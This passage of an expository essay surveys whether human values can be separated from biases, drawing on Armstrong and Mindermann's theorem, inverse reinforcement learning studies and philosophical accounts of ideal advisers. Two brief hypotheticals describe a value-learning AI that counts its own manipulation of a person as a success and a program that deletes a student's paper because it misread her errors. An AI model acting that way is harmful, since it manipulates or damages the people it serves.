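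This ambiguity also limits how well anyone can help. Regret here means the difference between what the best policy would have achieved and what the chosen policy achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, there is a reward function on which the helper's regret is at least half of the worst possible. In the cake example, always bringing cake is the worst policy if the woman hates it, and never bringing cake is the worst if she loves it. Tossing a coin limits the helper's regret to half of the maximum in either case, and no policy can guarantee less.

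The same ambiguity affects judgements about manipulation. Suppose an advertiser gets the woman to eat twice as much cake. Under one compatible pair, she now wants more cake and is rationally getting it. Under another, her wants are unchanged and the advertising has led her to act against them. Her behaviour fits both, so an AI system that learned her values only from her behaviour could count its own manipulation of her as a success.

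### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face data that fit more than one theory. Every sunrise so far fits both the theory that the sun will always rise and the theory that it will stop rising next Tuesday. We prefer the first because it is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. One might hope that the same preference would rule out the anti-rational cake-hater.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their proof has two steps.

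First, anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra piece of program, of length a:

K(policy) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + a

Secondly, anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with another short piece of program, of length b. To get the rational version, give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. To get the anti-rational version, reverse the sign of the rewards and have the planner pick the lowest. The indifferent version has no rewards, and its planner just outputs the policy. So:

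K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + b ≤ K(any compatible pair) + a + b

If a person's policy took a million bits to describe and a and b were 200 bits each, no compatible pair could be shorter than 999,800 bits, and the degenerate pairs would need at most 1,000,200. An observer who favours short programs would have almost no reason to prefer another explanation to the degenerate pairs.

A similar argument applies to the correct pair, if there is one. We can reverse the sign of its reward function and adjust the planner to reverse it back. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite. For the present-biased cake-eater, the new pair describes a woman who wants to be ill and dislikes the taste of cake, but mistakenly acts as if she wanted to be healthy and liked cake.

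These results assume a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of one. In an artificial language, the correct pair could have the one-character name "0" and every other pair a very long name. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could meet this requirement by dividing the situations into two groups and using the indifferent pair for one and the rational pair for the other.

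They also believe that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case Occam's razor would count against it. This is a conjecture, because proving it would require a definition of "correct", which would already solve the problem. They argue that a correct pair would have to include the exact size of each bias, such as how much more anchoring affects what people pay for chocolate than what they pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions that people answer differently. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's lottery choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule.

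This is reasonable evidence that no short rule is known, but weaker evidence that none exists. The disagreements might even suggest that no single pair is correct. The main result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the correct pair were as simple as possible, the degenerate pairs and its own reversal would be about as simple.

The reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does also shows why any behaviour maximises some utility function. This includes inconsistent behaviour, as long as each situation includes the whole history that led to it. For example, the traveller who paid ten dollars to get back to her Amsterdam ticket maximises a function that gives her a point for each trade she made. Saying that someone maximises a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour unless we limit what the function can reward.

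### What observers add

The theorem applies to observers who assume only that the planner and the reward function are simple. It leaves open whether sensible further assumptions are available and whether people have true values to find. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". They point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem holds for human observers too, people must share assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is.

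An obvious assumption is that people are roughly rational. This would exclude the anti-rational cake-hater and the woman who takes cake for no reason, but not the rational cake-lover, who makes no mistakes. To conclude that the woman eats more cake than she really wants to, we need to assume something else.

Armstrong's first suggestion was that people are right when they say they regret something. If the woman says "I shouldn't have done that" after every slice, her words are evidence against the cake-lover only if we assume that she means them and is right. Saying them is also behaviour, and a planner can produce the words as easily as the eating. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers relying on everything people say about their values, and objects that people lie, mislead and contradict themselves. One could train a program to detect the unreliable statements, but somebody would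 have to label the examples, and those labels would be human statements too.

Armstrong then looks at how people recognise a bias, using three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, buyers hear a random number and offer more for a product if the number is high. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them, and Armstrong would bet that compliments bring higher offers. In the third, everything is broadcast to the world. The buyers' offers might change by the same amount each time, but Armstrong would call the first change a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between.

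Armstrong's explanation is that people understand themselves through stories about a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy. An insult engages those emotions but a random number doesn't, so people treat the number's effect as an error. They tend to see a small preference unconnected to the rest of their lives as a quirk they could lose without becoming someone else. Armstrong admits that this is vague and that different people and cultures would tell different stories. He didn't run the three experiments, but they work as thought experiments because most readers will sort the cases as he does.

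A reader of his post applied the same idea to money pumps. Someone who loses money by trading in circles might enjoy the trading, and someone who enjoys being influenced by random numbers might happily pay for it. People call these patterns biases because they don't believe anyone cares about such things, and this belief comes from psychology, not from the choices.

Another option is to label some clear biases, such as anchoring, and use a program to identify others. This would work if biases resembled one another more than they resembled preferences. But anchoring has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias, and some biases may be closer to preferences than to other biases.

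### Looking inside the procedure

The theorem is about behaviour, so an observer who also knows how a person arrives at her actions has more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A woman holds a full house, and her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely. But he has been betting with great confidence. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this situation, wanting the money and wanting Bob to win are exactly opposite reward functions.

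The procedure behind the call would depend on what the woman wants. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while if she wants Bob to win, she estimates her chance from his manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the procedure would know which outcome she wants.

But the observer has to know that one part of the procedure stands for the cards and another for Bob's manner. This is easy to tell when a programmer has labelled the parts, and much harder in a brain. The observer also needs a normative assumption that links the procedure to her values. For instance, suppose someone is prone to anchoring but doesn't account for it when she predicts her own bids, and covers up the anchoring number whenever she remembers its effect. If we assume that a person's picture of herself is a guide to what she values,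 it seems fair to say that anchoring isn't part of her values.

### Who decides what is relevant

The difference between the random number and the insult suggests a more general rule, that responding differently to two situations with no relevant differences is an error. The commenter's claim that an answer should not change when a subway car replaces the trolley relies on this symmetry rule. *Normative assumptions* puts the rule in terms of logic. Nobody calls you inconsistent for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day matters to what you want to eat. To find an inconsistency, we have to know which situations count as the same, so Armstrong describes rationality as mainly a theory about what doesn't matter.

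The rule works well for anchoring. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, everyone answered the same question, and nobody thinks the wheel was relevant. But the rule shows only that something went wrong, not which group's estimates were closer to what they would have been without the wheel. It also misses consistent errors, because someone who always underestimates how long her work will take still treats like cases alike.

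Whether refusing to push the man in the trolley case is an error depends on who decides what is relevant. If each person decides for herself, a believer in double effect can say that using a man's death as a means matters, so her refusal is not an error. But she might not be the best judge, because people are often unaware of what influenced them. If the majority decides, the refusal is still not an error, since most people refuse. If a philosopher or a programmer decides, the answer depends on that person's view of what matters.

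A commenter on Goetz's cases tried to avoid the choice with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Another commenter applied this to the trolley case, with five people on the track and one large man. The commenter would have a 5/6 chance of being on the track, and so preferred a society in which people push the man. But this treats all six people as interchangeable and ignores how each dies, which believers in double effect object to. A third commenter protested that nobody ever chooses a society in this way.

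### Learning the errors from examples

In practice, an observer might need only weak assumptions and could learn the rest. The "easy" problem in AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, is the one in the theorem, where the observer already knows everything a person would do. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites the post alongside the theorem, then tests how much an observer can learn with a little help.

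One example shows why the wrong error model is dangerous. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The likely explanation is that people underestimate how long things take. A program that modelled only present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

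The researchers simulated agents walking around small grid maps on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal. Others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their steps would take them, or present-biased in either the naive or the sophisticated way. Each agent also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network modelled the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a move for every square. The researchers could also run it backwards to infer the rewards from an agent's moves.

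In both methods, the researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps. In the first, they also assumed that the rewards were known on some maps. The network learned the agent's planner from 7,000 of these maps, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In the second, no rewards were known, but the researchers assumed that the agent was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the real one. For comparison, the researchers also used networks that treated every agent as optimal or as noisily rational. The score is the reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the twelve agents.

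| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0 |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from maps with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn both | 86.4 |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6 |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The last row illustrates how, as the theorem implies, a system can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want. When the network learned both parts without starting from an optimal planner, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet on new maps it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network that started from an optimal planner.

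Shah and colleagues were only moderately encouraged, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. An exact planner that assumed perfect rationality scored higher than the first learning method for every agent without noise, including the biased ones (98.1 against 86.9 for the optimal agent). But it scored below 10 for some noisy agents. The researchers concluded that AI systems will need to combine learning with knowledge of human biases. They tested only simulated agents on simple tasks, and they concede that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The simulations also had known rewards to score against, which nobody has for a real person.

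A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about her values than a rational person's. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a map with a dangerous hole and rewards beyond it. A rational person would walk away from the hole whatever the rewards were worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which reward is larger.

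### When the error model is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small inaccuracy does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any error model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by as little as you like, and for whom those actions are the most likely ones, but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. The researchers constructed this person by changing her probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. They consider it unlikely that a real person's differences from the model would fall exactly there.

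The encouraging result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the average difference between the model and the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error. The researchers found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, even though the condition sounds natural.

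The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. From these recordings, the researchers built a model of human play. As they gradually changed their error model from near-perfect play towards this one, the reward they inferred became more accurate. But the only unknown was the position of the pad, and everybody agreed that the players wanted to land on it. The experiment shows that we can correct for errors when we know what kind of thing a person is trying to do. It wasn't designed to test whether we can tell errors from a different goal, such as wanting to crash.

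Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are less optimistic. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) worked out exactly which departures from the standard error models leave the inferred values intact, but it counted an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not, with no degrees of error. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) added degrees of error and criticised the way Hong and colleagues had measured them. Suppose one reward function gives eating cake 0.01 and another gives it −0.01, and both give refusing it 0. The numbers are very close, but eating the cake is best under the first function and refusing it is best under the second. A function that gives eating cake 1 is much further from the first, but eating the cake is best under both. Skalse and Abate therefore used a distance that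 is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They found that a very mild inaccuracy in the error model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values.

The two groups' results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' guarantee holds only under their condition and by their measure of error. They also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the guarantee where the condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

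### Testing people instead of watching them

An observer who can intervene may learn things it could never learn by watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, while an AI system sees her choices but not the results. The user has a range of beliefs about each option's success rate. In each round, she draws one plausible rate for each option from these beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate.

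The first kind of bias they consider is a fixed misperception. Suppose a user always notices successes but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40 per cent of the time will seem to her to work 70 per cent of the time, because she also counts half of the 60 per cent that fail. She will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the option worked 70 per cent of the time. The researchers proved that no method that uses only the choices can tell these two users apart better than guessing would, however many choices it has. In simulations, every method they tried was right about half the time.

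The second kind is confirmation bias, in which a user is more likely to dismiss a failure the more she already trusts the option. The system can help reveal this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops trusting the option and leaves it, but a biased user dismisses the failures and stays. In simulations, the system needed 16 rounds to separate the two types reliably when it could force the user's choices, and 27 when it had to wait for her to choose the option herself.

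The same test can fail to detect a fixed misperception. If a user sometimes misses successes but always recognises failures, forcing failures gives no evidence about her bias. Nobody has shown whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. The researchers didn't test human users. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

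Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when interventions are allowed. A complete policy already includes what a person would do after sixteen failures, and an unrestricted planner can account for that behaviour as well as any other. Biechy and colleagues can identify the biased user because they assume that she wants successes and chooses by a known rule. Without those assumptions, someone who stays with a failing option might be ignoring the evidence, acting out of habit, or pursuing a goal that the system doesn't know about.

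## The view that there is no line between values and biases

Armstrong and Mindermann left open whether people have true values. Goetz had already argued in 2010 that nobody could separate such values from the rest of the person. On his account, "value" and "bias" are labels that observers put on parts of a single system. When two observers disagree about a label, there may be no fact that makes one of them right.

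### One brain without compartments

Goetz blamed a view of the mind that philosophers took from geometry. A geometer has a set of propositions and rules for drawing conclusions from them, and can improve the rules without changing the propositions. If values were like the propositions and thinking were like the rules, an adviser could keep a person's values and improve their reasoning.

He doubted that any brain works this way. The same movement can fit several descriptions. Suppose a moth steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle, one disputed explanation of how moths fly. When it circles a lamp, it may believe the lamp is the moon, prefer to have a light on one side, or simply be running a motor program. A child who snatches her hand from a stove may value not getting burned and believe that hot things burn. She may also just dislike touching hot things, or have a reflex that involves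 neither a value nor a belief.

Goetz's human example is an "allegedly true" story from a recorded lecture. A psychology professor used to pace in front of his class. His students agreed to look interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right, and by the end of the semester he was lecturing entirely from the front left corner. When they asked him why, he was surprised, because he hadn't noticed. Goetz thought there was no right answer as to whether the professor had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that became a bias when he still stood there the next semester.

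An adviser who wrote down the professor's beliefs and gave them to a better reasoner would leave out the corner, because the professor had learned it as a habit. Goetz concluded that a value consists of what a person knows, how they process it and the surroundings they live in, and that changing any of these changes the value. He was writing about plans to give human values to artificial intelligence, a task he thought had no complete solution. The more a machine differs from us and its environment differs from ours, the more sets of values would fit human behaviour equally well.

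This view goes further than the theorem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, an observer who could read the woman's procedure would learn whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob to win. Goetz denies that brains separate wants from procedures like this, but his examples don't show that they never do. Reflexes may have no wants behind them, but a poker player who has counted the tens can explain what she is after. Even the professor is less mysterious than Goetz suggests, because he liked attention and didn't know what was producing it, an ordinary combination of a want and a missing belief. Only his behaviour in the next semester is hard to classify.

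### Where a disposition came from

Goetz also tried using evolutionary origin as a general test for errors. Few people see sex with contraception as a mistake, so most seem to put what people want ahead of what the desire evolved to achieve. If they applied that rule everywhere, they would also have to protect some less attractive dispositions. The taste for fat and sugar would be a value even where it ruins people's health, and so would the fear of snakes in a world full of friendly mechanical snakes. Goetz added the enjoyment of violence, which he thought came naturally to men. He could find no principle that made enjoying violence an outdated instinct and sex with contraception a genuine preference.

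In Goetz's view, people think they have a principle for telling values from biases because they share the outlook of their own time and place. Homer's Hector, whose outlook was different, hopes that his son will come home carrying the bloodstained armour of a man he has killed. Goetz compared a person's preferences to a network that can settle into many stable arrangements. To someone in any one of these arrangements, it seems obvious which dispositions are values, but that person is judging them by other values in the same network.

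One reader saw no problem with calling all these dispositions values. A taste for sugar can be a real value that the wish for health outweighs, so someone who turns down a doughnut doesn't have to regard her appetite as an error. This is a good reply because it shows that people can often decide what to do without sorting their wants into values and biases. Goetz agreed that people resolve such cases by weighing one want against others, but he thought the result depended on the whole set of other values and could change with a different set.

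Another LessWrong contributor encountered the same problem after first deciding that the desire for justice was a bias. The contributor argued that the desire has a plausible history, since it resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating, which does well in repeated games. The contributor also argued that other means could achieve the same end better, such as a cheap two-month course that reformed murderers.

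Then the writer noticed that the same argument applied to love and friendship. They also have plausible evolutionary histories, and game theory might suggest more efficient ways to do what they evolved to do. The writer wanted to keep love anyway, and realised that people who want to punish murderers say much the same about justice.

So this argument can't be a general test for errors. We can learn from a disposition's history how it helped our ancestors reproduce, but few people have reproduction as their overriding aim. A better means is relevant only to someone who wants the original thing as a means, such as a voter who wants prisons only to prevent crime.

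### Values that sabotage other values

The same writer proposed placing all dispositions on a continuum instead of sorting them into two groups. Some matter more to us than others, and some interfere more with the rest. Love and beauty matter a great deal and seldom interfere. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one knew it would happen, matters very little and leads to bad decisions. On this view, correcting a bias means overriding a less important value for the sake of more important ones. Even a good value can sometimes do harm, as when an engineer cares so much about a machine's beauty that the machine works badly.

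The proposal explains why people agree about anchoring but disagree about punishment. It also lets whether something counts as a value or a bias depend on circumstances, as Goetz thought it should. For example, a taste for sugar did little harm when people rarely found any.

But when two wishes conflict, each can be said to sabotage the other. If a city's spending on punishment takes money from its schools, its spending on schools also leaves less for punishment. We can't say which wish is sabotaging the other until we know which matters more. If that depends on how strongly a person feels, an addict's craving would rank very high. If it depends on what the person would endorse after careful thought, then reflection, rather than sabotage, separates values from biases.

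Placing values and biases on a continuum brings back a standard of error. A disposition is a mistake to the extent that it hinders what a person cares about more than it helps, by that person's own weights. This is close to measuring dispositions against a utility function, except that a disposition can be more or less of a bias. It also has an unwelcome result for people with bad values. If an extortionist sometimes lets a victim go out of pity, and pity interferes with everything else he cares about, his pity would count as the bias.

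### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists often try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, and treat the result as what the person really prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. Psychologists have explained many of the faults, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would form its preferences.

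They describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

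Better reasoning may not remove the inconsistency. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts settle which is better, he will choose it wherever it is on the counter. Otherwise, he will still feel drawn to the more prominent dish, and it is hard to name a principle of reasoning that he would break by taking it.

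If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily. That ranking would not be a preference that Joe had all along.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends this use of corrected preferences, denies that it requires an inner agent. In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) recounts Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one. We can say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that some part of her is already rational. Beck builds on this to define a person's corrected preferences as the ones she would have if her beliefs, preferences and intentions were consistent with one another, however she came to have them.

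Beck's definition avoids the implausible psychology, but it has the same weakness as the money pump, since people can usually become consistent in more than one way. The woman could give up her binges, or she could keep them, stop regretting them and care a little less about her health. Most of us think giving up the binges is the correction, but we can't explain why by appealing to consistency alone.

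### Preferences that depend on the question

If people had a fixed set of values for gambles, they would put a higher price on whichever gamble they preferred. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to test this. One pair was:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
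| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair and, about an hour later, gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Students chose the safe bet about half the time, but usually asked more for the long shot. Of the 173, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In the second experiment, people gave the highest price they would pay for each bet. In the third, they gave selling prices and played the bets for money. The percentages are shares of all the pairs that people judged.

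| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices, 173 people | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices, 66 people | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Real bets, selling prices, 14 people | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students in the first experiment who reversed rated their preferences as strong as consistent students did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

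Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss. They don't adjust enough, so in the first experiment they priced long shots $3.56 above their average value. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, differences in the amount to win affected prices but not choices, and differences in the amount to lose affected choices but not prices.

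This suggests that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them. A defender of fixed preferences could reply that the prices are wrong, because people anchored on a number and adjusted too little from it, and that the choices show what people really want. That may be right, but the choices depended heavily on the size of the possible losses. People took the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and only 34 per cent of the time when the safe bet had the larger one. They may truly hate losing, or choosing may have drawn their attention to losses.

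Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which Lichtenstein asked a student about his preference reversal. He had consistently preferred a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points to one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, yet he had priced the first at 400 points and the second at 550. He thought this was strange but had no qualms about it. She then led him through a money pump, in which he would pay 550 points for the second bet, swap it for the first, and sell that back for 401, losing 149 points each time.

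He saw the point and said he might change something, but he couldn't find a change he believed in. He could have lowered his price for the long shot from 550 to 399, but only to look rational, because he wouldn't really have sold it for that. He also knew that he would be happier playing the safe bet. He might have done better to challenge the pump itself, since 550 was his price for selling the long shot, and she had asked him to buy it at that price. One interview can't show how people in general would respond, but this student had no settled preference to fall back on once he saw the inconsistency.

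### When neither option is better

The student's answers conflicted, but other people may have no ranking of two options at all, even after careful thought. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) presents an argument for this by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose you taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither seems tastier. If they were equal, any improvement to the pie should make it tastier than the sorbet. You like the pie better with whipped cream, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. So the pie and the sorbet were not equal, though neither was better.

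No utility function can represent this. If the pie and the sorbet both get 10, and cream adds even 0.1, the pie with cream gets 10.1 and you should prefer it to the sorbet. Some philosophers say such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. In her view, when your reasons don't settle the choice, you can commit to one option and so give yourself a reason to choose it. If she is right, choosing the pie need not reveal an earlier preference, and choosing the sorbet would not have been a mistake.

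One might object that you can't tell which dessert you like more. Chang replies that you have tasted both and are the authority on how they taste to you. This reply isn't decisive, because the cream may add less enjoyment than you can detect. Her argument is more convincing when different kinds of value conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

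The usual worry is that traders could exploit such people. A diner might swap her pie with cream for sorbet, and then the sorbet for plain pie, because she has no preference between sorbet and either pie. She would end up with plain pie, which she likes less than pie with cream. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a rule that prevents this, under which a person never accepts an offer she likes less than something she has already turned down. The diner would refuse the plain pie because she has already given up the pie with cream. Someone with the same tastes who started with sorbet could accept it. An observer who assumed that everyone has a utility function might see this difference as a bias about past trades, although both people are choosing sensibly.

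Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. People judge options with concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe an option and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-step model of decisions in which a person evaluates the options by each concept separately, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides. Using a utility function means assuming that this weighing is always possible.

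They still allow that people make mistakes. They explain many biases as reasonable uses of limited time and mental effort, and they would treat decisions made after longer deliberation as better evidence of people's values. So one can reject the utility function as a description of what people value and still distinguish values from errors.

### Clear cases and the need for advice

Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, which is a problem for the view that there is no line between values and biases. Goetz accepted that most biases in the psychological literature really are biases, because they distort judgements in many areas and have nothing to do with anyone's values. But he thought that psychologists had deliberately concentrated on such biases, and that someone who looked at all of human behaviour would find many cases that nobody could classify.

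Infante and colleagues make a similar concession about energy companies that sell the same product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and it is reasonable to call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever customers think of them. The question in the wheel-of-fortune experiment also had a correct answer, but nobody can look up the correct price of a mug. The view is therefore most plausible as a claim about cases where a person's aim is unsettled. When the aim is clear and success can be measured independently, people can identify errors fairly easily.

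But advisers also have to act when the aim is unclear. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting such answers with a model that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses. The doctor would then remove both distortions and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. Infante and colleagues doubt that this uncovers what the patient really preferred. Someone who has just read that a risk is 1 per cent doesn't believe it is some other number, so he may have no false belief about the risk to correct.

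They would still let the doctor use the method, provided she regards it as tidying the data to fit a model. Similarly, an economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where that person truly lives. Beck objects that preferences tidied this way reflect the adviser's standards and so are poor evidence of what is good for the patient.

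Sugden has suggested judging policies by the opportunities they give people to choose, without asking what preferences lie behind their choices. That might work in the cafeteria, but an unconscious patient can't choose. His doctor has to settle on one consistent version of what he said, and if Infante and colleagues are right, she will have to decide part of it herself.

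## The view that a mistake is what a person would give up on reflection

The doctor whose unconscious patient had given inconsistent answers could ask what he would have said if he had fully understood the treatments, pictured living with each result and taken his time. Many philosophers define a person's values in this way. On their view, something is a value of yours if an improved version of you, who knew more and reasoned well, would want you to want it. A mistake is a gap between what you want and what that version would want you to want.

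Like Hausman's account of corrected preferences, this definition doesn't require a rational agent inside the person, so it could apply even if her present wants conflict. It also allows for two kinds of mistake, wanting something that would make her unhappy and failing to want something she would enjoy. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also supposes that he would love pineapple but doesn't want it because he has never tasted it.

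### Three versions of the improved self

Philosophers disagree about how to improve the person and what to ask her afterwards. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis each proposed an influential version of this view.

| Philosopher | How the person improves | What then counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | She exposes her desires to as much criticism by facts and logic as possible | What she still wants |
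| Railton | She gains full and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation, and makes no errors about means | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Lewis | She imagines the thing as fully and accurately as possible | What she would want to want |

Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Murphy (1999) points out that this procedure uses only established facts, while Railton requires full information. So in 1900, before anyone had established that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's desire to smoke might have survived Brandt's procedure but not Railton's.

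Railton's wording is roundabout because he wanted to avoid what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. Suppose a hiker is lost in fog and wants a map. Her improved version knows every path and doesn't need a map, so if we asked what the improved version wanted for herself, we would conclude that the hiker is wrong to want one. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, quotes Railton's solution. We ask the improved hiker what she would want her ordinary self to seek if she were back in the ordinary hiker's condition and circumstances, and she says a map.

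Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), starts with the schema that our values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He holds that to value something is to want to want it. His ideal conditions require accurate imagination but, as Sobel notes, not knowledge of every truth.

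These details can determine whether a drug addict's craving counts as a mistake. The craving might persist however much he learned about the drug, and then it would pass Brandt's test. But if he wishes he didn't have the craving, the drug is not one of his values by Lewis's definition. Railton's account would probably give the same result as Lewis's, since the improved addict knows what the drug does and doesn't want his actual self to want it.

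Railton was defining what is good for a person, which is narrower than what she values. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck may have made no mistake about what she valued, even though dying was not good for her. To use Railton's procedure as a test for mistakes in general, we have to let the improved version of the person care about other people too.

Rosati (1995) calls these accounts "Ideal Advisor" theories and explains that they appeal partly because they seem to make very different lives comparable. Someone who knew exactly what it is like to be poor in a democracy, and to be secure without political freedom, would presumably prefer one of these lives or rank them equally. The standard could be correct even if nobody could apply it when they had to choose.

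### Being wrong about your own values

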